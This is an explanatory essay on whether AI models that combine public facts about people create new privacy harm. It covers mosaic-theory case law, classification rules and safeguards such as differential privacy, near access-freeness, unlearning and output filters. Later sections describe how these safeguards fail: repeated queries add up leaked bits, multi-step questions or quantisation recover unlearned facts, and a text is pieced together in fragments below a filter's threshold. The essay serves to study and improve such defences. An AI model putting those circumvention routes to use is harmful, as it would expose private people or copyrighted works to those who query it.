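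The figures on memorisation are less relevant to facts about people. The researchers generated large amounts of text and counted how often it contained copied passages, whereas a user who wants a profile asks about a particular person. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave mostly correct birth dates for famous people, and a model can give a correct date without copying a sentence. The brief concedes that word-for-word reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy risk. It rightly says that a plausible guess, such as "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago", does not show that the model has stored anything about John Doe. But guesses of this kind do not explain the hundreds of thousands of correct facts about named people in the GPT-4.1 database.

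Nolte and colleagues take the opposite position under EU law and also overstate it, writing that if information about you was on a website, GPT probably knows you. In the study by Staufer and Morehouse, most participants who tested their occupation said that it was online, yet GPT-4o seldom got it right. A court that accepted Nolte and colleagues' claim would find personal data about many people whom the model cannot describe, while one that accepted the brief's argument would miss most of what models recall about well-known people. The EDPB's test and California's wording avoid both errors because they depend on what someone can get out of a particular model.

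## Does putting known facts together create a new harm?

Putting known facts together can harm someone even when each fact was already available. The collection may reveal something that no single fact does, or it may let many more people find and use the facts. Privacy scholars, courts and military officials accepted versions of this idea long before language models existed, and critics replied that it has no clear limits. How much harm a model adds depends on what its user could have assembled without it, how accurately, and with how much time and money.

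### Two kinds of injury

*A Taxonomy of Privacy*, by the legal scholar Solove (2006), lists aggregation, the combining of scattered details about a person, among sixteen kinds of privacy problem. Each detail reveals little on its own, but together they can reveal things the person did not expect anyone to know when she gave them out. Aggregation can also be useful. The digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group mentions in its summary of the article that Amazon combines a customer's purchases to recommend products.

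Solove treats increased accessibility as a separate problem, in which no new fact comes to light but people can reach the old ones more easily. The Halden answers can cause both kinds of injury. The conclusion about the glucose sensor is new, and the company loses its lead over competitors as a result. The table of eight engineers contains nothing new, but it gives a stranger all their details in one place.

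The leading American case on accessibility concerned the Medico family of Pennsylvania. The state's crime commission had linked the family's company to organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four Medico brothers. The FBI released the records of the three who had died but withheld those of Charles, who was still alive.

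In Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee (1989), the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold its summaries of people's criminal records. Courthouses and police stations already held public records of the arrests and convictions, but the Court found "a vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search and a computerised summary in one place. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy people have when records about them are scattered. The Court also took the government's spending on compiling the summaries as evidence that the information was not freely available.

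*Access and Aggregation* (Solove 2002) argues that people expect a limit on how accessible information about them is, even when it isn't secret. Critics object that public facts stay public. If a reporter can lawfully spend a month reading courthouse files and summarize them on one page, it is hard to see why the same page becomes harmful when a computer produces it in a second. But although a court file that three people read in a decade and a search result that anyone can open are both public, the search result puts the person named in it at much greater risk.

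There is some evidence that ease of access matters by itself. Norwegians could long look up one another's taxable income, but few did so until newspapers put the records online in searchable form in 2001. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%. The incomes were already public, so only the effort of finding them had changed. However, unhappiness about one's income rank is a milder harm than being stalked or losing a job.

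The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives a different reason why using published information can still be harmful. Under her 2004 theory of contextual integrity, people share information in settings that have their own norms. Whether a use respects those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to describe her illness to a specialist but not to her employer. An engineer who lets a conference print her name and project expects other engineers to read it. If a former partner uses a chatbot to add that entry to a file on her movements, both the recipient and the terms have changed.

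Nissenbaum's account explains the harm well when the norms are settled, as in medicine. It is less helpful for chatbots, because people have not yet agreed on what a stranger may reasonably ask a chatbot about them. Nissenbaum also allows that a new practice can be better than the norm it breaks, so a collection that breaches a norm deserves a close look but may still be justified.

### Secret directories

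Designers of secure databases encountered this problem in the 1980s. In 1989, the computer scientist Teresa Lunt gave what became the standard example, an intelligence agency's telephone book in which each entry is unclassified but the book as a whole is classified. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a US government guide from the 1990s, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues describe similar rules for a list of Army units and for reports of network faults. An enemy gains little from knowing that one circuit is down, but a list of every broken circuit could show where one more failure would bring down the network.

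The guide distinguishes two forms of the problem. In data association, two kinds of item are harmless apart but sensitive when linked, such as an employee's name and salary. The table that links eight of Halden's 40 employees to Leeds and to past work on glucose sensors is an example. In cardinal aggregation, the items are all of one kind and the risk comes from having many of them, as with the telephone book or a directory of all 40 employees.

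American law on official secrets recognises that combining unclassified facts can create a new harm. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

Cardinal aggregation has always had doubters. Ashby and colleagues report that officials found it difficult to decide how many Army units a list could include before it became secret, and that some researchers considered such rules "fundamentally unsound". The doubters are right that if anyone may see any entry, someone can copy the whole directory one entry at a time. The rule therefore protects the directory only while copying it takes more effort than an enemy is willing to make. Software that can request every entry overnight can expose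 a directory that was safe for years, even though the secrecy of its entries hasn't changed.

Part of the difficulty comes from counting entries without deciding what the count should protect. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency wants to hide by restricting its telephone book, which could be its total size, the staff of one section or the names of a few special employees. Each answer leads to a different limit. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, likewise argue that a database's owner should be able to specify particular secrets and protect them against overdisclosure. Halden could specify the sensor as its secret. In that case, 32 names from accounts and sales would reveal nothing about it, while the names of the eight sensor engineers might be enough to give it away.

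### The mosaic theory

The same dispute arose in constitutional law over police tracking. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. In 2005, investigators in Washington attached a GPS device to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer, and tracked it for four weeks. Anyone could have seen the Jeep on any of those trips, and the Supreme Court had held in 1983 that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. But in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that a month of tracking was a search, because nobody would see all of the trips, even though passers-by might see one.

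*A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law review article, defines what lawyers call the mosaic theory as the idea that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in a certain quantity of information without having one in its parts. Judge David Sentelle disagreed with his appeals court colleagues about the theory, replying that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero," according to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

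The arithmetic is right, but information doesn't combine by addition. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 1% chance that Halden is planning a glucose sensor in Leeds. Suppose also that the staff moves are five times as likely if the plan exists as if it doesn't, the engineers' shared background six times as likely, and the clean-room lease eight times. Taken alone, the three facts raise the competitor's estimate to about 5%, 6% and 7.5%. If the facts are otherwise independent, one multiplies their effects. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 240 to 99, and the estimate becomes

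240 / (240 + 99) ≈ 71%.

No single fact would justify spending money on a rival product, but the three together might. The figures are invented, and real facts would overlap somewhat, since a firm that moves engineers usually needs premises for them. But the overlap would have to be very large for the three facts together to have no more effect than one.

The Supreme Court decided Jones in 2012 on the narrower ground that the investigators had trespassed on the vehicle by attaching the device. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions in which they considered long-term GPS tracking an intrusion on privacy. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that before computers, following someone for weeks was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that the police would not do it. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning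 to a robbery suspect's phone records and held that obtaining seven days of location data was a search. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, considers Carpenter the case in which the Court finally recognised aggregation under the Fourth Amendment.

Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that courts should reject the theory. Courts traditionally ask whether each step of an investigation, taken by itself, was a search. Under the mosaic theory, steps that were each lawful when taken can together become a search. Courts would have to decide whether that happens after a week of tracking or a month, whether two days of GPS data, a day of camera footage and a list of phone calls count together, and whether police must discard all of an unlawful mosaic or only the last piece. Kerr accepts that the worries behind the theory are legitimate, but he thinks courts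 can deal with them step by step, without a rule that police officers cannot apply in advance.

A Cato Institute commentary on the appeals court's ruling calls Kerr's objections forceful but concludes that some shift towards a mosaic view is necessary, because technology makes easy what used to be too laborious to attempt. Carpenter did not resolve the matter. Two years later, Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, recounted Kerr's finding that some lower courts had adopted the theory and others had rejected it.

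The threshold question arose again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to hand over location data for phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google's records, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, led officers to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was not a search because the data revealed too little. On June 29, the Court held that it was a search.

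The main reasons in Justice Elena Kagan's opinion are that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on an intrusion passing a certain size. Kagan also notes that a limit would cause problems. If the first six hours were exempt, for example, officers might take a whole morning's data, wait half an hour and then take the afternoon's.

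These are close to Kerr's questions, and the Court avoided them by protecting the short record as well as the long one. Aggregation still matters in the Court's reasoning, but it is the aggregation in Google's database rather than in the two hours of data. Because the database records nearly everywhere a phone has been, officers can decide afterwards which hours they want. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the search was reasonable.

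Similarly, one chatbot answer about one engineer reveals little, but the person asking can choose any of millions of people, and can do so after an event has made someone interesting. The comparison is limited because Google held private records of people's movements, including into their homes, while the Halden facts were on public pages. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect Halden's engineers from a competitor or a former partner.

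Kerr's objection is therefore strongest against rules that officials must apply in advance, and weaker as an argument that the harm doesn't exist. Halden lost its secret even though the competitor's estimate rose gradually from 1% to 71% and nobody can identify the exact point at which the loss occurred. A rule that needs a threshold can set it where the injury occurs. For an anonymous writer, that is when the details fit only one person, and for Halden it might be when a competent rival would think the plan more likely than not.

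### Secrecy claims and journalism

The legal scholar David Pozen argued in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that governments can use the mosaic argument to withhold almost anything. An agency can claim that a harmless document might be the piece an enemy is missing, and outsiders cannot test the claim because they do not know what the other pieces are. Pozen thought judges had become too ready to accept such claims. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government refused to publish the names of hundreds of people it had detained. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2003, reasoning that a complete list could show terrorists how the investigation was going. Judge Sentelle wrote that opinion, but seven years later he did not accept the mosaic argument about Jones's journeys.

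The two cases raised different legal questions, but the contrast between them justifies Pozen's suspicion. Companies could make similar claims. Halden might demand that a chatbot refuse all questions about its premises, staff and suppliers, on the ground that any answer could supply the last fact someone needs to infer a secret. The best reply is to require anyone who makes a mosaic claim to name the fact that the collection reveals and explain how it follows from the parts. Executive Order 13526 similarly requires a compilation to reveal an additional association that itself deserves secrecy. Halden could meet such a requirement for the sensor, perhaps by explaining the inference to a judge in private, but not for its entire public record. A judge may still find it hard to decide whether a clever rival would draw the conclusion.

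Journalists and researchers have the opposite worry, since much of their work consists of putting public facts together. The investigative group Bellingcat traced the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 to a Russian brigade, largely from photographs, videos and soldiers' own social media posts. International investigators later reached the same conclusion. Bellingcat's work took away some of the soldiers' practical obscurity, but it also helped the families of the 298 people killed learn who had supplied the weapon.

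American freedom-of-information law shows how this can go wrong. When a request affects someone's privacy, agencies weigh that interest against the public's interest in disclosure. In the Medico case, the Supreme Court counted only the public interest in learning what the government was doing, so a businessman's alleged links to organised crime added almost nothing to the case for disclosure. The Justice Department's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition* (2004) quotes an appeals court on the effect: "something, even a modest privacy interest, outweighs nothing every time." The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press complains that the Court skewed the balance, and Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, writes that the decision dramatically changed how such requests fared.

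That criticism is persuasive, but it concerns how courts weigh the harm of a compilation, not whether the harm exists. A court could accept that Charles Medico had an interest in keeping his record obscure and still order its release because his company had allegedly profited from a congressman's corruption. The ruling also left the underlying records open, so a reporter could still search the courthouses.

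### Search engines and data brokers

Another objection is that a chatbot adds little because the harm is already widespread. Search engines have gathered pages under people's names since the 1990s, and American data brokers sell addresses, phone numbers and lists of relatives. But the European Court of Justice did not treat search engines as harmless in Google Spain, and the record of data brokers is no more reassuring.

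In 1999, Liam Youens paid an internet firm called Docusearch to find out where Amy Boyer, a New Hampshire woman, worked. A subcontractor got the address by calling Boyer under a pretext. Youens drove to her workplace, shot her and killed himself. In 2003, New Hampshire's highest court reasoned that a work address is not private if the public can readily see the person going there. But it held that someone who sells personal information must take reasonable care, because stalking is a foreseeable risk.

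That ruling separates whether a fact is secret from whether a particular person already has it, which the objection treats as one question. Boyer's colleagues and customers knew where she worked, but the person who wanted to kill her didn't. The false phone call makes the case worse than simple aggregation, but the danger came from giving an ordinary fact to someone who had shown particular interest in her.

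Models add less harm when the facts they give are already easy to get. If a broker already sells an American's home address for a few dollars, a chatbot that gives the same address adds only convenience. But brokers mostly sell fixed fields of data about named people. A model can also read free text, such as a conference programme or a forum post, and use the details to work towards a name, as the tests on Hacker News users showed.

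### What AI changes

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared 321 reported incidents with Solove's 2006 list to find out which privacy risks AI had changed. The incidents came from a database that journalists and volunteers maintain. The researchers counted a risk as created if AI's capabilities had made the harm possible, and as exacerbated if the harm would have existed anyway but AI had increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity.

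They arrived at 12 risks. AI's capabilities created new forms of identification, distortion, exposure and unwanted disclosure. For example, software can now generate fake pornographic images of real people. AI also created one category missing from Solove's list, physiognomy, which uses software that supposedly detects traits such as sexual orientation from someone's face. The demand for training data worsened surveillance, the reuse of data for new purposes, data breaches and what Solove calls exclusion, where people neither know about their records nor have a say in them.

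The incidents date from 2012 to 2023, so they reflect little of what assistants with web search can now do. Lee and colleagues also checked 69 cases that the database had not labelled as privacy issues. They found privacy risks in 11 but no new kind of risk, so their list of kinds is probably fairly complete for the period. Reported incidents are a poor guide to how often each harm occurs, particularly for aggregation, because a competitor who compiles a table of Halden's engineers has no reason to tell a journalist, and the engineers may never find out.

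By these definitions, most aggregation by language models exacerbates an old harm, since the FBI compiled criminal records without such models. But the line between exacerbating an old harm and creating a new one blurs when the scale increases enough. A patient person could compare one anonymous account with one LinkedIn profile by hand, but nobody would compare hundreds of profiles with tens of thousands of accounts that way. For most of the people involved, the risk did not exist in practice before language models.

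### A test of added harm

A more useful comparison is between what a person compiles with the model and what that person could have compiled without it, considering both cost and accuracy. If the person could have assembled the same collection for about the same money and with the same errors, the model adds no harm, however unpleasant the collection is. If the person could not or would not have assembled it without the model, the model adds most or all of the harm.

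Falling costs affect the number of people who try as well as the effort of each. Let *n* be the number of people who compile a profile of someone, *a* the share of those profiles that are correct, *h* the average harm from a correct profile and *e* the average harm from a false one. The total harm is

*H* = *n* × [*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *e*],

and the added harm is *H* with the model minus *H* without it.

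Suppose that 20 people would each pay an investigator £300 for a five-fact profile of a particular person, and that the investigator gets all five facts right 95% of the time. The investigator would produce 19 correct profiles and one with an error. Now suppose that 2,000 people ask a chatbot for such a profile. If each fact is right 75.5% of the time, as in the GPT-4.1 database, and the errors are independent, about 490 profiles would be entirely correct and 1,510 would contain an error. The chatbot is far less reliable than the investigator, but because more people use it, it produces more correct profiles as well as more flawed ones.

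The increase in harm would be smaller than those counts suggest. Someone who will pay £300 for a stranger's address is probably more dangerous than someone who types a name out of curiosity, so *h* falls as *n* rises. Many flawed profiles would also be harmless, because their errors are minor, such as a wrong university, or nobody acts on them.

Combining records can also produce false facts about people. TransUnion, an American credit agency, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and added a warning to the credit files of people whose names matched. Both sources were legitimate, but different people can share a name. One customer, Sergio Ramirez, could not buy a car in his own name after the dealer saw the warning. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 people sue because businesses had received their reports.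 It ruled that another 6,332 could not sue because the false warnings about them had stayed in TransUnion's files.

Solove criticises the ruling because a false file can make someone lose a loan or a job and because the label itself causes distress. He cites it against the legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo, who argue that his list of privacy problems has no clear boundaries and can include almost any harm involving information. Solove replies that narrow definitions do more damage than broad ones because they lead courts to overlook real injuries. This dispute matters less for aggregation than it seems, because one can ask what a collection lets someone do to a person, and how many people now have it, without first defining privacy.

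For Halden, the result of the test depends on who is using the model. A competitor that already watches Halden could have read the same profile pages, conference programme and property notice. An analyst might have needed a day or two, and would probably have been more accurate than a model answering from its weights, which may contain nothing about a firm of 40 people. A model with retrieval mostly saves the analyst's time, so it adds little harm. It adds much more if a rival that had never heard of Halden uses software to ask the same three questions about 5,000 instrument makers. At two days each, an analyst would have needed about 40 years, so nobody would have done it.

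The engineers have more to lose than the company. Suppose one of them has left a violent partner, changed her surname and kept Leeds off her profile. The partner knows only that she used to work on glucose sensors at Halden. To find her himself, he would have to think of checking conference programmes, notice an unfamiliar surname beside a familiar project and connect it with a newsletter about the move. He might manage that if he were persistent, but a chatbot with web search could do it in minutes, even if he didn't know any of those documents existed. The added harm could be very large, and it would come mostly from one correct answer given to one person.

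Listing a novel's cast usually creates little new harm by this test. Anyone who has read the book can list the characters and their relationships, and fans of popular novels have already done so online. A model saves an evening's work and may add characters that don't exist, as one did when it made up numbered agents. A cast list also contains no personal information. The author loses money only if people use the output instead of buying the novel or a companion guide. That is unlikely for a dozen names and more plausible for a detailed retelling of every scene.

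The time saved matters for novels too, because a 300,000-word novel takes about 20 hours to read and a retelling may take one hour. But free plot summaries already saved readers that time long before chatbots, so a model adds harm only through what it provides beyond those summaries.

Under American copyright law, a work can infringe even if anyone could have compiled it from available material. The *Seinfeld* quiz book infringed, even though any viewer with a video recorder could have written it.

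## Which protections work for groups of facts, and where do they fail?

Most protections for language models limit what a single record, work, fact or answer can reveal. They are weaker for groups of related facts, because the remaining facts can imply a missing one and small disclosures add up over many questions. Protections that change the weights still apply after someone downloads the model, but filters, refusals and limits on questions work only while the provider runs the model.

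### Removing data before training

A developer can leave documents out of the training data or remove repeated copies. Removing copies makes a model less likely to reproduce whole passages, but does less to keep it from learning facts. Suppose thirty websites carry the notice of Halden's lease word for word, and five newsletters mention the lease in their own words. Software that removes duplicates will cut the thirty notices to one and keep all five newsletters. The newsletters probably matter more, since models in the experiments with invented biographies recalled facts far better after seeing them in several wordings.

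Removing every mention of the lease is harder. A search for "Halden" would miss an article about "a Leeds maker of measuring devices". Even if a search finds every mention, the remaining text can still imply the fact, much as GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from its distances to other cities.

Copyright raises a similar problem. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) calls a dataset golden if at most one item in it stems from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset could include the cover of the album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. Building one takes legal judgement and knowledge of works outside the dataset. Cohen considers it feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for the amount of text a large model needs.

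Removing data from an existing model means retraining it, which He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, call prohibitively expensive for the most advanced models. They add that copyrighted text is usually of higher quality, so excluding all of it can make a model considerably worse.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise while the model learns. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, give the standard definition. A training method *T* is differentially private if, for any datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in at most one record, and any model *p* that training could produce,

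e^(−ε) × Pr[*T*(*D′*) = *p*] ≤ Pr[*T*(*D*) = *p*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*T*(*D′*) = *p*].

ε sets how strict the limit is. With ε = 0.5, adding or removing one record makes any resulting model at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular record was in the data could raise that estimate to about 1.6% at most. The limit holds no matter how many questions they ask the model, because it applies to the trained model and not to each answer.

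For a group of records, the factors multiply. Removing ten records one at a time changes the probability by at most 1.65 at each step, so ten steps change it by at most 1.65¹⁰. In general, *k* records can change it by up to

(e^ε)^*k* = e^(*k*ε),

which for ε = 0.5 and *k* = 10 is e⁵, or about 148. The estimate of 1% could now rise to 60%. A real model may reveal much less than this maximum, but the guarantee no longer rules it out. With ε = 5, a value that Cohen uses in an example, the factor is already 148 for one record. For ten it is about 5 × 10²¹, which limits nothing in practice.

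Differential privacy protects individual records, but one fact can appear in many of them. If ten documents mention Halden's lease, the weaker limit for ten records applies to the lease, even though the stricter limit still applies to each document.

Records about different people can also be correlated, and differential privacy doesn't prevent a model from revealing facts about one person through other people's records. Suppose a clinic trains a model with ε = 0.5 on notes about four members of a family, all of which mention an inherited heart condition. A sister has never been a patient there, but what the model learned from the other four can reveal something about her. The four records together have a bound of ε = 2, so an outsider's odds that the family carries the condition could rise by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. An initial estimate of 10% could rise to as much as 45%.

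A developer can treat the whole group as one unit. To keep the factor at 1.65 for ten records together, the developer must lower ε to 0.05 for each record, which takes more noise and makes the model less accurate. The developer must also know which records belong together. A user account can show this when one person wrote them all. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) studies software that summarises collections of texts such as complaints and reviews. A guarantee for each record gives no fixed limit for a user who contributed many, so Razeghi caps each user's total contribution. If each complaint counts for at most 1 and the cap is 3, the software scales a user's twelve complaints, with a total weight of 12, down to a quarter of that weight.

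Documents about a family or a firm share no account number that links them. Halden's landlord, the newsletters and the engineers all wrote separately, so capping each author's contribution would barely reduce the combined influence of their texts.

### Near access-freeness

Because copyright does not cover facts, Vyas and colleagues proposed near access-freeness, a condition on a model's answers rather than its weights. It compares the model with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular work.

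Let *C* be the work, *x* a prompt, *p* the model and safe_*C* the safe model. The model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every work and every prompt, its answers diverge from those of safe_*C* by at most *k* bits. On the strictest measure of divergence, no answer is then more than 2^*k* times as likely from *p* as from safe_*C*. If *V* stands for all answers substantially similar to *C*, it follows that

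*p*(*V* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* × safe_*C*(*V* | *x*).

The limit is useful because a model that never saw a work is extremely unlikely to write it by chance. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) measured a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that a model trained on openly licensed text would write a typical 50-token passage from a protected book. With *k* = 20, the protected model could be about a million times more likely to write the passage, but the probability would still be at most about 1 in 10⁶³.

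Vyas and colleagues also describe how to build such a model. A developer splits the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each possible answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose one model writes out a poem half the time and the other writes out a different poem half the time. Each poem has almost no chance under the other model, so the combined model writes neither. If reviews quoting the first poem are in both halves, both models may memorise it, in which case the method fails.

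The condition protects facts much less. Picking an engineer's city out of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, so a model with *k* = 20 may name it with certainty even when the safe model could only guess. Vyas and colleagues accept this, noting that a leak of a few bits can be a serious privacy violation but is unlikely to infringe copyright.

The allowances also add up. If each answer may diverge by *k* bits, *m* answers may together diverge by *m* × *k*. The typical passage of 50 tokens corresponds to about 230 bits, so with *k* = 20 the guarantee no longer excludes it after twelve answers. Cohen proved that such leakage is possible by constructing models that satisfy the condition for any *k* above zero and still let a user recover the entire training set. Each answer is slightly biased towards the next bit of the data, like a loaded coin. One answer reveals almost nothing, but enough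 answers reveal the bit, and the user then moves on to the next.

Cohen built these models to prove a point, and he grants that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. But an attack doesn't need an unusual model if the user can keep asking. When each answer has a 1% chance of copying a work, 300 answers will include at least one copy about 95% of the time. *VA3* (Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, 2023) used repeated requests to attack a version of the method for image generators. Cohen considers the results good evidence that the method can fail, though the attacked version differed somewhat from the original.

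The most practical recent system of this kind comes from He and colleagues. At each token, it mixes the probabilities of a strong model with those of a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text, and keeps the divergence within a budget. In tests on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, it closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, and in one pairing it took only 1.1 times as long to run.

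Vijayavallabh then calculated what the budget guarantees. The system allows 3 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 600 nats for a 200-token answer. Reproducing a typical protected passage of 50 tokens takes only about 160 nats, so the guarantee doesn't rule out copying it. Copying did fall in tests, but the proof that makes the method appealing doesn't guarantee that drop. At a stricter setting of 0.5 nats per token, the proof only keeps the chance of writing the passage below 63%.

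Vijayavallabh's alternative is to draw *n* answers from the safe model and serve the best one. This uses at most ln *n* nats for the whole answer, or about 4.2 for 64 answers. Over *m* questions the total is at most *m* × ln *n*, so with 64 answers per question it nears the 160 nats of the typical passage after 38 questions. If the operator cannot trust the software that picks the best answer, the 38-question limit must apply jointly to all users who could pool their answers, which few public services would accept. If the software is trustworthy, no limit is needed in practice, but every answer still comes from the safe model, which is much less capable than the best commercial models.

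Cohen's own definition applies to what the user ends up with after all their questions, so it covers a novel pasted together from hundreds of replies. It starts from a clean room, where the user works with a model trained without the work in question. A careful user is one who would copy a protected work there with probability at most *β*. A training method gives clean-room protection if such a user's real chance of copying any work stays below a chosen limit *κ*.

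Differential privacy provides this protection if the dataset is golden. Leaving aside a small error term, Cohen's limit is

*κ* = (e^ε × *N* + 1) × *β*,

where *N* is the number of copyrighted works that the data draws on. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and a user whose clean-room chance of copying is one in a billion, the limit is about 3%. A less careful user with a chance of one in a million gets no protection, because the formula gives a number above 1. Nobody can check how careful a user is, so Cohen proposes a simpler rule for who pays. The provider would cover any infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts can establish by examining the data.

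### Unlearning one fact among many

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces certain content. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, identified which words became more likely, and then trained the original to make those words less likely. They judged the result by how the model completed sentences about the books and by the probabilities it gave to particular words.

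TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, uses biographies of invented authors, so testers know exactly which text a model learned the facts from. They compare the model's answers before and after unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such tests for treating facts as independent. A model that no longer names Person A as the head of a company may still report that Person A oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. Wei and colleagues had a strong model reason over the remaining facts and found that existing tests overestimate how much models forget. The strong model could infer the deleted fact even from facts that the unlearned model held with little confidence.

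Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this into a definition. Let *K* be the facts a model knows, *U* the facts that unlearning removes and *R* a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. Write Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*) for everything that follows from the remaining facts. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *f* only if

*f* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*).

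Suppose the fact to remove is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". Removing it isn't enough if the model still stores the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and that he is Camila's husband. One of those facts has to be removed too, along with at least one from every other set of facts from which the model could infer the answer. Removing a single family fact can require removing more than ten others.

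Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and trained four models on them. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four methods. The targets were to remove at least 80% of the facts needed for deep unlearning and keep at least 80% of the others. On average, no method met both targets on any model. The best result at the required level of removal kept 77% of the other facts, so removing one relationship also removed roughly 160 of some 700 unrelated facts. The Harry Potter method did worst, keeping at most 21% of the other facts at that level. Larger models did better, but even the largest had only 8 billion weights.

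Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested newer and larger models on relationships from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still deduce it from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. For each model, the researchers picked the 100 facts that could be deduced in the most ways. They compared removing only these facts, removing every supporting fact they found, and a compromise they call a minimum cut. The minimum cut removes a small set of supporting facts, chosen to block every known way of deducing the target facts with the least loss of other knowledge.

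The table shows the results for one unlearning method. The forgetting score is 0 if the model retains the supporting routes as strongly as before and 1 if it has lost at least one fact on each route. The researchers also checked for damage to nearby facts up to three links away.

| Model | What the researchers removed | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
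| Qwen3.5-27B | Only the 100 facts | 0.79 | 89% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Also all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 65% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Also the minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 88% |
| Gemma4-31B | Only the 100 facts | 0.57 | 90% | 75% |
| Gemma4-31B | Also all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma4-31B | Also the minimum cut | 0.70 | 90% | 71% |

Gemma's perfect score is meaningless because the model no longer gave its former answer to any nearby question and failed the reasoning test completely. The minimum cut avoided that damage but left many of Gemma's routes usable. When the researchers used less compute by adjusting Qwen through a small add-on to its weights, and removed only the 100 facts, three of the five methods left the supporting routes stronger on average than before.

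Forgetting also became harder as the number of facts to forget grew. With the minimum cut, the average score across five methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search missed more of the routes to the additional facts. The same difficulty would arise with a request to remove a whole family or a firm's entire staff.

Testing with only direct questions can also overstate how well a method works. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models, using direct questions and six kinds of question that take several steps. They scored each method by the share of a model's original accuracy that it removed. One method on Llama 3.1 8B removed 72% for direct questions but only 27% for questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. For example, if everyone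 on Halden's sensor team moved to Leeds, an engineer who did not move was not on the team. Another method on Qwen3-14B removed 80% for direct questions and nothing for the backward ones. In some cases direct questions leaked more, so testers need several kinds of question.

Qian and colleagues also found that users could recover supposedly deleted knowledge, for example by sampling many answers or repeating key words from the question. Rounding a model's weights to save memory, as many people do when they run one at home, can undo the small changes that unlearning makes.

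Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. Before unlearning, the models recalled a fact more often if it had closer ties to the rest of their knowledge, but after unlearning this relationship reversed. Before running the unlearning, they used this pattern to predict which prompts would leak. Developers could use such predictions to decide which requests need more than the removal of a single fact. The *GONE* benchmark (2026) scores methods on leakage through several steps and on how many of the surrounding facts they preserve.

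Unlearning doesn't affect retrieval, so a chatbot with web search can still answer from Halden's property notice while the notice is online.

### Filters that judge one answer

A provider can compare each answer with an index of protected texts and block any long match, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Filtering can work against copied text because the index contains the text to match. But if the filter blocks matches of 50 words or more, a user who gets 40 words at a time could still collect an 80,000-word novel in 2,000 answers. If the provider lowers the threshold, the filter starts to block ordinary quotations and common phrases.

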